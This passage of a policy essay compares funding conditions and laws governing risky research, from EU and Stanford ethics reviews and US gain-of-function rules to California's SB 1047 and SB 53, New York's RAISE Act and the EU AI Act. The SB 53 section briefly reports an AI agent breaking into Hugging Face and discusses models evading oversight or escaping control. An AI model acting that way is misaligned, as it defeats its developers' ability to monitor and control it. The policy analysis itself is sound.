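4. The experts can clear a project, clear it with conditions or refuse it. Conditions become part of the grant contract. They might require the researchers to appoint an independent ethics adviser, for instance, or to report on tests for bias.
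5. The Commission can check on the project while it is running, and end the grant if the researchers break the ethics rules.

The Defence Fund's review is similar but includes more military questions. Applicants must say which functions of a weapon will be autonomous, whether AI could make the weapon indiscriminate, and how people will keep control of the most important decisions.

Both reviews start from what applicants say about themselves. ENAAT (2025), a network of groups that oppose the arms trade, calls the Defence Fund's self-assessments "a box-ticking exercise" and complains that the checks are not transparent. ENAAT overlooks the later stages, when independent experts can disagree with the applicant. But those experts work mainly from the applicant's description, and in defence projects outsiders are unlikely to find out what the experts missed.

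Most of the AI questions are also about people a particular system might mislead or treat unfairly. A project could answer all of them well and still publish a training method that helps someone else build a much more dangerous system.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Most American universities have no equivalent of the European review. Their institutional review boards protect people who take part in experiments, so an AI project with no human participants can usually skip this review. Under federal rules, the boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from research.

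In 2020 a group at Stanford University, including the computer scientist Michael Bernstein and the political scientist Margaret Levi, set up a review to fill that gap. They persuaded the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI to withhold its grants until researchers had completed the review. Each team submitted a short statement with its proposal, describing the risks to society, general principles for reducing them and how the project would apply those principles. After the institute picked proposals on scientific merit, a panel from fields such as medicine, law, philosophy and engineering read the statements. The panel could send comments, ask for a written reply or arrange a meeting.

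The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. It most often raised possible harm to minority groups, the need to consult the people affected, dual-use risks, and data that left some groups out. It eventually supported all the projects. In a survey afterwards, 58% of the researchers who responded said the review had influenced their project's design, and all who responded were willing to go through it again.

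Those researchers were judging their own behaviour, and a review that had blocked some of them might have been less popular. Still, if the researchers' account is right, a change in more than half the projects is a good result for a page or two of writing. The review took little effort because it came before anyone had started work. The institute kept the requirement for later rounds of grants, and other Stanford funding programmes adopted it, including some for environmental research.

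Many of the first-year grants were small, worth no more than about $75,000, enough to pay for a student and some computing time. The institute also chose to give the panel this power, and a university that wanted faster results could take it away.

### Nine limits in 40,514 funding notices

The US government could use its own grants in the same way, but it hardly ever has. In 2023 public housing officials used federal crime-prevention grants to buy security cameras, and some turned the cameras on their own tenants, using facial recognition and collecting evidence for evictions. When members of Congress complained, the housing department replied that nobody had broken the rules of the grant. It then banned the use of future grants for automated surveillance. Agencies can rarely add conditions once the money has gone out, so they need to decide on them when they write the funding notice.

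For *One Bad NOFO* (short for "notice of funding opportunity"), Bateyko and Levy (2025) collected 40,514 notices from 2009 to 2024 on the government's grants website and searched them for terms such as "machine learning". After discarding irrelevant matches by hand, they had 407 notices that promoted or paid for AI. AI was a subject of research in 124 of these. Another 109 only suggested it as a useful tool, and 108 paid for education and training.

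Only nine of the 407 notices put explicit limits on AI. Some called for disclosure. In a 2024 notice, the Energy Department asked for the methods and staff behind any AI work, and in a 2018 notice on human trafficking, the Justice Department required grantees to hand over their prototypes for outside auditing. Other notices discouraged or banned AI. The Library of Congress barred grantees from making teaching materials with tools such as ChatGPT. The Environmental Protection Agency refused to fund "black box concepts" such as machine learning for treating polluted water. The State Department excluded AI from one programme partly because it had no expert who could judge the proposals.

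Worries about copyright, unexplained predictions and a lack of qualified reviewers led to these bans. None of the bans Bateyko and Levy describe was a response to the danger that research might produce a harmful AI system.

The count omits bodies that fund much of the government's AI research. The study left out defence and intelligence agencies, which have their own rules, and its data did not include the National Science Foundation or the National Institutes of Health, which post their notices elsewhere. The nine notices are therefore good evidence about how civilian agencies treat AI in ordinary grants, but weak evidence about laboratory research.

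The omission was partly deliberate. In 2024 the Biden administration required agencies to manage the risks of the AI they used, but it exempted grants, which campaigners had asked it to include. The Trump administration's 2025 replacement also exempts them. Under Biden, the parallel policy on biological research did attach risk controls to funding, so the government knew how to write such conditions.

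### Changes in 2026

The clearest change in 2026 expanded what public money can fund. EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call* (2026) reported that in June the EU extended its research and innovation funding to defence, with a new €100 million call for growing defence companies. This weakens the civilian rule that had kept military AI out of the EU's ordinary research grants.

The Defence Fund received 612 proposals for about €1 billion in 2026, 49% more than the year before, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Defence Fund sees record project proposals under 2026 funding calls* (2026). Its weapons exclusion still applies, but the regulation covers funding only until the end of 2027. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would repeal that regulation and move defence research into a larger European Competitiveness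 Fund, so the exclusion will lapse unless the new law repeats it. Member governments agreed a negotiating position in June 2026 that would keep the new fund's rules closer to the old one's and give them more control over awards, according to The Brussels Times' *EU advances plan to consolidate funding tools, pushing clean tech, defence* (2026).

American and British funders do not appear to have added comparable limits on AI research in 2026. Under the White House plan, political appointees would choose research grants and could in principle turn down a dangerous AI project.

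### How much frontier work can these conditions reach?

Very little, directly, because a company with private investors can turn down any grant whose conditions it dislikes.

A funder can apply a condition beyond the project it pays for. Under the rules on recombinant DNA, an institution that took NIH money for any such research had to follow the rules in all of it. A similar rule for AI would cover every AI laboratory at Stanford, including those with private sponsors, but not OpenAI. American courts might also object if the rule restricted what researchers published about work that others funded. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal AIDS funding adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because it controlled their speech outside the funded work.

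Governments have slightly more influence as customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and it could have attached safety conditions to them. But the full $800 million would be less than a third of one percent of one year's private investment in American AI. A company would probably accept conditions on its Pentagon work, but it would be much less likely to let the Pentagon decide how it trained its next commercial model.

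Grant conditions could do more at an earlier stage, because companies use ideas that universities publish. In 2022 researchers at Stanford and the University at Buffalo, some of them with federal grants, released FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of the main calculations in a language model. AI companies soon adopted it, and it helped them train larger models and handle longer documents. A public funder could have reviewed the project before it began, but reviewers would have seen a proposal to save time and memory on a standard calculation, and it is hard to think of a condition they would have attached.

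## Pathogen research: US funding rules from 2011 to 2026

A proposal to make a virus more contagious is easier to recognise as dangerous than a proposal for a faster calculation. The US government has spent fifteen years writing funding conditions for virus experiments of this kind. These are now probably the most detailed rules in the world for dual-use research, but they don't apply to companies that take no federal money.

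Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of it is uncontroversial, such as engineering bacteria to produce insulin. The dispute is about experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, usually to learn what a natural strain might turn into. Supporters think these experiments help scientists design vaccines and spot threats early. Critics reply that a single escape could start the kind of pandemic the research is meant to prevent.

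### The bird flu papers of 2011

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each made a virus based on H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects people, but more than half of those known to have caught it by then had died. The NIH helped fund both projects. The government first confronted the risk of misuse after the papers had been submitted to *Science* and *Nature*.

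The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, recommended in December 2011 that the journals publish the conclusions but not the methods. The journals could ignore this advice, but they waited while officials looked for a legal and practical way to give the full papers only to people who needed them for public health. Officials never found one. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to a 60-day moratorium on such experiments. They kept it up for a year, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

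At the end of March 2012 the board reversed itself, voting unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and 12–6 for Fouchier's. Members had learned that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets than they had first believed, and that the findings might help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild strains. Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted no, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to get that result. The Dutch government, which had more power than the board, made Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending his revised paper to the journal. It granted the licence, and both papers were published by June.

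The board could have achieved little by keeping to its original position, because the viruses already existed, Fouchier had described his work at a conference, and many people had read the manuscripts.

### A list, a pause and a secret panel

The government began to move the review earlier, to the funding stage. In March 2012 it issued its first policy on "dual-use research of concern", its term for the most easily misused work in the life sciences. Funding agencies had to check their projects for seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed pathogens and toxins. A companion policy in 2014 made universities set up their own review committees. A list is easy to follow because a laboratory knows which organisms it keeps, but it covers only the dangers somebody has already thought of, and this one included no coronaviruses.

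Government laboratories had several accidents in the summer of 2014. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its workers to live anthrax, and a scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the NIH campus. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more dangerous to mammals. It asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily. The pause halted 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten of them.

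The NIH kept funding gain-of-function work on coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology even during the pause, according to Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*. NIH officials have long maintained that those experiments did not meet the definition of gain-of-function work. The effect of a funding condition depends heavily on who applies the definition, and in this case the NIH applied it to research it was funding.

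The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a new framework. An agency that wanted to fund work likely to create a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen was supposed to send the proposal to a department panel, which would weigh the risks against the benefits. By 2022 the panel had reviewed three projects. The department did not name the panel's members or publish its reviews. The public learned of the first two approvals, for work by Fouchier and Kawaoka, from a reporter at *Science* in 2019.

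The agency that wanted to fund the work also chose whether to send it for review, so it could avoid review by deciding that the definition did not apply. That may be why the panel reviewed only three projects in almost five years, though such experiments may also be rare. The Wuhan experiments never went to the panel. Britschgi reports that the panel let almost everything it reviewed go ahead unchanged.

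Researchers without federal money could skip the panel. In 2022 a Boston University team modified the virus that causes COVID-19. University officials said the rules did not cover the study because it had no federal funding, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

### The 2024 policy and the executive order

COVID-19 made the dispute much angrier. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus reached people from an animal or a laboratory, and the NIH had helped pay for experiments in Wuhan on distantly related bat viruses. In 2022 the advisory board proposed widening the rules so that reviews also covered work on pathogens that kill only a small share of the people they infect, since COVID had shown how much damage such a virus can do if it spreads easily (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022).

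In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy merged the existing policies into one. The new policy covered more experiments than the old ones but fewer than the office had first proposed, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Funding agencies would still decide which proposals needed the stricter review.

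Universities had a year to prepare for the new policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order also directed the office to write a strategy for research that receives no federal money. Earlier policies had not covered such research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

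Two days after the order, the NIH stopped accepting proposals for dangerous gain-of-function research, and in July it suspended funding for 40 existing projects. About half involved tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly, and doctors can usually treat it. Almost none of the 40 projects involved viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a fierce critic of gain-of-function research, told Britschgi that the NIH staff in charge of virology had failed to report their projects. If he is right, the presidential order did not fix the weakness of the 2017 framework.

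The White House office missed its 2 September 2025 deadline for the new policy. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who advised the NIH on drafts until it let him go in August 2025, saw no practical reason for the delay. In the discussions he knew about, officials were arguing over how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the whole process on national security grounds. The policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, and the government released it on 28 July.

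### What the 2026 policy requires

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) drops the list of agents. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research. An experiment with any biological agent counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes:

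1. making the agent more harmful;
2. weakening the body's useful immune response to it, or the effect of a vaccine;
3. making it resist treatment or escape detection;
4. making it hardier or better at spreading;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or recreating an agent that has died out.

The research must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that stops hospitals working properly or trade losses that hurt farming. If it meets both tests, no federal agency may pay for it. A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work where experts would see more than a trivial chance of such a result. An agency can fund that work only after a review to make sure it will not become the banned kind.

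Under this definition, a new coronavirus would not be exempt just because it was not on a list. But researchers now have to predict what an experiment will do, which is much harder than looking up a name.

Every researcher who applies for federal life-science money must first decide whether the project falls into either category and state the answer in writing. The university must appoint an official to certify that its applications are truthful. It must also have an institutional review committee of at least five people who know enough biology to judge the work and have no conflicts of interest.

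The biggest change is the creation of a single independent federal review body that will serve every agency and give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable. It must disclose its members' names and publish a yearly report on its recommendations, without sensitive details. The funding agency still makes the final decision. The body's independence is limited because the funding agencies set it up and it will include government officials, but it is harder for one institute to influence than its own staff.

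The body can also audit up to 25% of negative attestations a year. These are statements by researchers that their work is in neither category. This power answers Ebright's complaint well, because it lets the body find projects that programme staff have overlooked or kept quiet about. However, 25% is a maximum, and the body would comply with the policy even if it audited nobody. Auditing a full quarter would be a very high rate compared with the US tax authority, which audits well under 1% of individual returns. The NIH alone makes around 10,000 new research awards in a typical year, so auditing a quarter of those would mean about 2,500 files, and the policy sets aside no staff or budget for this.

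Anyone who breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for new life-science money for up to five years. The government may treat a researcher's violation as the university's own. Recipients must also confirm that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. That term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times what a fraud cost it and lets an insider who reports the fraud receive a share. A university that makes a false attestation could therefore owe far more than the original grant.

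### One proposal, step by step

Suppose a veterinary scientist at a large university wants a federal grant to find out why a cattle vaccine is losing its effect. One of her planned experiments might produce a strain that vaccinated cattle cannot fight off.

1. She compares the plan with the seven outcomes. She isn't trying to defeat the vaccine, but she thinks it could happen, and an outbreak would be very expensive for farmers. She declares the project potential dangerous gain-of-function research.
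2. She and the university's committee write a first analysis of the risks and benefits, and the responsible official certifies the application.
3. The agency likes the proposal and asks for a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. A plan for making the dangerous strain safely would not be acceptable. She has to change the experiment so that the strain never appears, perhaps by studying samples from past outbreaks instead.
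4. The federal review body considers the revised plan and recommends that the agency fund it.
5. The agency makes the plan a condition of the grant, and the university committee checks on her at least once a year.
6. If a resistant strain turns up anyway, she must stop at once and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours.

At step 1 she could have persuaded herself that the risk was too remote to mention, but the agency might have disagreed, or an auditor might have picked her file. Under the policy, she could lose her funding and her project for honestly failing to recognise a dangerous result as well as for hiding one.

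### The same research with private money

If a foundation pays for the project at the same university, the researcher needs no federal attestation or review. But because the university takes federal money for other life-science research, it must check her project against the definitions and report it to its main federal funder once a year. Under the policy, such universities are only "strongly encouraged" to prepare plans for preventing and stopping dangerous work, and are not expressly forbidden to host it with non-federal money.

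Universities may well apply the policy more strictly than its text requires. The University of Florida's *July 2026 United States Government (USG) Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences* interprets the policy as requiring compliance for all research on campus, regardless of who funds it. The University of Michigan puts federal and non-federal proposals through the same screening questions. A university with hundreds of millions of dollars in federal grants has little reason to risk them for one foundation's project.

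If she moves to a company that has no federal funds, she no longer has even a duty to report. The government encourages such companies to adopt similar procedures and warns that failing to do so may count against them if they later seek federal money or contracts, but a company that never intends to seek either can ignore this.

Some laws would still apply to the company. Anyone who keeps dangerous pathogens or toxins on the federal select agent list must follow the select agent rules, which carry legal penalties. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the company would also have to follow the city's ordinance if it used recombinant DNA. But neither law is a national ban on making an unlisted pathogen more dangerous.

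According to a footnote in the policy, stopping this research at every US institution would require further legislation. For now, an interagency group will "explore" what to do about privately funded work. This gap in coverage matters more than it did when the NIH paid for nearly all the research. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) noted that people who had made fortunes in cryptocurrency were spending heavily on research to prevent pandemics.

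### Research done only on a computer

The university scientist with the federal grant might work only on a computer, training an AI model to predict which changes to the cattle disease would make the vaccine ineffective. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work, even if it produces designs for new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's lists of concern. The rules do apply if her proposal includes plans to make one of the designs in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI.

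There is a reasonable case for drawing the line there, because a design on a screen cannot infect anyone. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, reviewed the evidence and found that AI helps mainly with digital tasks, while the need for hands-on laboratory skill remains a substantial barrier. Producing a design also usually requires ordering DNA from a company, which can check what it is making. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who asked lawmakers to make such checks compulsory. By November there was a national screening policy, and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* was advising research organisations to prepare for the policy's purchasing deadlines.

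However, the policy's definition of serious harm includes an "information hazard", meaning knowledge that is dangerous in itself. A researcher could use a federal grant to build a risky model and put it online, where someone with no federal grant could use it. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which 61.5% of the potentially dangerous AI biology tools were already fully open source. The advisory board was already discussing the risk from software in 2022.

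I think the exemption is too broad. Most computational biology is useful and harmless, so a ban would be absurd, but a funder already paying for a model could easily require a safety review before its release. Like other grant conditions, this requirement would not cover the large AI companies' general-purpose models, which may be just as useful to someone planning harm.

### Mirror organisms

The policy also bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms, which would be microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that make up all known life. Nobody has made one. Scientists worry that immune systems would fail to recognise them, so an escaped mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

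In this case, many of the scientists asked for restraint themselves. In December 2024, 38 researchers, some of whom had worked towards mirror cells, warned of the danger in *Science* and urged funders not to support attempts to make mirror bacteria. They thought success was at least a decade away. Some private funders have since said they will not fund such work, which extends the restriction to money outside the federal policy's control.

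This is much like the recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974 and shares its weakness, which is that a funder who disagrees can ignore it. It is easier to sustain while the goal is distant and expensive and no career or company depends on reaching it. 虎嗅网 reports that no government has passed a law against the research, and scientists disagree about whether a ban would be premature.

### Objections from scientists

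The most common complaint, even among people who wanted stricter rules, is that the policy's wording is vague. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has campaigned for stricter rules since the bird flu papers, thinks the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, believes the policy is meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general.

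The seven outcomes describe a lot of ordinary science. Researchers often adapt a human virus to mice to test a vaccine, and this changes which species the virus infects. Tuberculosis researchers study how the bacterium becomes resistant to drugs. Whether such work is allowed depends almost entirely on the phrase "significant negative societal consequences", which sensible reviewers could interpret differently. A footnote says that reviewers should weigh the medical benefits against the harm, but the policy's opening pages describe the banned research as unacceptable in any circumstance.

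The government responds in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from ASPR, the health department's emergency preparedness office, that one clear standard has replaced several complex and subjective ones. There is now one standard, but it is hard to call clear. A better defence would be that any test based on outcomes starts out vague and becomes clearer as reviewers decide cases. This standard will become clearer only if the yearly reports explain the decisions in enough detail for other researchers to learn from them.

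The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down these categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. But Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH's director, had said when Trump signed the order in 2025 that this research "does not protect us from pandemics".

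Both sides overstate their case. Since H5N1 reached American dairy cattle in 2024, health officials have checked samples for some of the changes that earlier laboratory work had linked to spread between mammals, so the research has had some use, though it is much harder to show that the research has prevented an outbreak. The policy leaves room for developing vaccines and treatments, but the 2025 suspensions stopped some work on antibodies, according to Huxiu (虎嗅网). This suggests that officials who apply a broad definition in a hurry will also stop research that most critics of gain-of-function work would want to keep.

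Delay is a smaller concern. The 90-day review adds to a grant process that often takes most of a year, and 90 days is only a target. In a declared emergency, or for work critical to national security, an agency head can request a review within 30 days. Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), asked what gap another committee would fill and who would choose its members. The 2017 panel conducted three reviews, which is a fairly good answer to her first question. Her second is still a good question, because the funding agencies will set up the body that judges the projects they want to fund.

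### Critics who wanted more

In 2025 Ebright feared that the policy would restrict only research in China and other countries of concern. The final text also includes a domestic ban and the loss of funds for violations, both of which he had wanted. It partly settles the argument that Nickels described, because it allows a review to be sped up for national security reasons but does not expressly allow it to be cancelled.

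Meeting the remaining demands would take an act of Congress. Some researchers have called for an agency separate from the bodies that fund science. The Risky Research Review Act, a Senate bill, would create a board within the executive branch to review proposed federal funding for high-risk life-science research. This would make review more independent but would not cover privately funded research. A 2024 *New York Times* opinion article, summarised by Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, called for a law covering the riskiest pathogen research regardless of who funds it. A new policy has been issued since then, but as of 2026 there is no such law.

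### Did the government meet its 2026 deadlines?

The deadlines run from 20 July, so the agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to publish guidance for universities. It is unclear whether they met either deadline. The policy gives the time limit for the guidance as 180 days in one place and 120 in another, and NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses 120. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own committees and procedures.

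Under the NIH notice, the suspension that began in 2025 will end only when both the review body and the guidance exist. If officials are late, researchers wait longer, including any whose work turns out to be harmless. The lack of an Ethics Advisory Board held up IVF research in much the same way after 1980. There is no sign that anyone intends such a delay here, but an unintended one would affect a laboratory in the same way.

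### The public's part

The policy encourages universities to put local residents on their review committees but does not require it. The five required members must all have biological expertise, so most of the Cambridge panel of 1976 would not have counted towards the minimum. The federal body will include specialists in ethics, public health and law enforcement, but the policy reserves no seat for an ordinary citizen.

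Older rules give outsiders a more secure role. The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA require each institution's biosafety committee to include at least two people from outside the institution to represent the community. Since June 2025, these committees have also had to post their meeting minutes online, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

The NIH is now rewriting those guidelines to cover biological hazards generally, and it has involved the public more than the White House office appears to have done. It held six regional listening sessions and considered more than two hundred comments before publishing a draft in August 2026, then took further comments until 19 October (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). The draft would require each institution to list its committee's current members on its website (NIH, 2026). Commenting on a draft still gives people much less power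 than voting on an experiment would, and the people most likely to comment are those whose work the rules affect.

The policy already tells universities to protect sensitive information with measures such as confidentiality agreements, which residents can sign as easily as professors. That would address an objection officials might raise, that lay members should not see plans that might help someone make a weapon. Residents would also bring a perspective the experts lack, because they live near the laboratory and have no grant application of their own that might come before the same committee next year.

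## AI laws in California, New York and the European Union

Most American rules on pathogen research don't apply to companies that take no federal money. The AI laws in California, New York and the European Union apply regardless of who funds the work. All three cover some of what a company does before it releases a model, mainly by requiring it to assess risks, write down its plans and report to officials. None clearly lets an official stop a dangerous research project. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have let a court do so, but the governor vetoed it.

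### The bill California's governor vetoed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train and cost over $100 million in computing, along with some expensive modified versions of them.

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training began, to protect the model against theft, to be able to shut down the training and every copy it controlled, and to write a safety protocol. The protocol would have had to explain how the developer would test the model, when it would shut the model down, and what it would do about the possibility that someone might use the model to create another powerful model. The bill would therefore have applied directly to research, but it was not a licensing law, because nobody would have had to approve the protocol.

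The bill also covered internal use. A developer could not release a model, or use it for much beyond training and testing it, if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This term meant disasters such as mass deaths from a biological weapon, or a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. The exception for training and testing applied only to the model itself, so a company that used one model to design the next would arguably have had to meet this standard.

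The attorney general could have asked a court to order a company to stop and to pay. For violations that caused harm or threatened public safety, the maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. If that computing cost $1 billion, the maximum would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for later ones.

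Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 (CalMatters, *SB 1047*, 2024). In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. His point about smaller models is reasonable, but it is a reason to cover more of them. The law he signed a year later uses the same computing threshold and imposes fewer duties.

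### SB 53

That law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has begun training a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

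A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's own oversight. But the company decides how much risk is acceptable, and it can loosen the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

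Before releasing a new model, a large developer must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments. A model that stays inside the company needs no such report, but the company must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency. It must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

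SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Its definition is narrow, and the theft of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Under SB 1047, a theft would have counted if it increased the risk of critical harm. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, in July 2026. If nobody was hurt, SB 53 would probably not have required a report, unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI's monitoring in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. SB 1047 might well have required one, because its definition included models that did dangerous things no user had asked for.

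The whistleblower protection is narrower too, covering only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. They can report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or their managers, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. An engineer outside this group who discovers a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking and may not help much if the danger is legal.

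SB 53 also forbids cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, therefore could not regulate them the way Cambridge regulated Harvard and MIT.

### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a bill closer to SB 1047. The original version banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required a yearly independent audit, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislators agreed to amend it. She objected that the original version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier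 AI Developers* (2026).

The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, drops the ban and the audits and copies most of SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless Congress overrides state AI laws first, as the White House has urged.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for coverage | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million in computing | Over 10²⁶ calculations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Same as SB 53, with a link to New York |
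| Duties before training starts | Safety protocol, security and shutdown capability | None specific to a training run | File a statement and pay a fee |
| Unsafe internal use | Banned | Allowed, with summaries to the state | Allowed, with summaries to the state |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Special whistleblower protection | Employees, officers and some contractors and advisers | Employees who handle serious risks | None |
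| Main maximum penalty | 10% of training cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

In some ways New York's law is stronger than California's. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and the developers will pay the office's costs. A company needs the office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months. The office may pass those summaries to other agencies, and it can add reporting requirements by regulation.

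Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists owners, addresses and contacts, and the office has no grounds under the law for rejecting a complete one, so the requirement does not work as a licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, roughly what Cambridge's $200-a-day fine of 1977 would be worth now, but Cambridge could also close the laboratory.

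New York's law covers companies, which grant conditions usually don't reach. It exempts universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models, but grant conditions usually bind universities.

### The European Union's research exemptions

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and applies in stages. It contains explicit exemptions for research, which *Recital 25* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) justifies partly by "freedom of science". A recital is an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles.

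Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI that its makers build and use "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This might cover the model that Google DeepMind helped build to simulate how a fruit fly walks and flies. The exemption lasts as long as science remains the only purpose, however dangerous the model is. A university that trained a model to deceive people could rely on it if the only purpose was to study deception.

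Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development on any AI system or model, including commercial work. The exemption ends when the company puts the product on the market or, for an AI system, into service.

### Duties that begin before release

The Act's strictest rules for AI models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate an equally capable model trained with fewer calculations.

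According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the notice can fall due well before training ends. In the notice, the developer can argue that the model isn't dangerous. The Commission can reject that argument, but the developer does not need permission to continue.

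Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find. They must report serious incidents and protect the models and the computers they run on against theft. They must also keep records of how they trained the models and give those records to the Commission's AI Office on request.

These duties seem to conflict with the exemption for research before release. The usual way to reconcile them is to say that a company's plan to put a model on the EU market triggers the duties, which then also cover the period before release. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice explicitly agree to assess risks throughout development and to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). The code lists the ability to automate AI research as one source of systemic risk.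 Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not. A company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way.

### Does internal use count in Europe?

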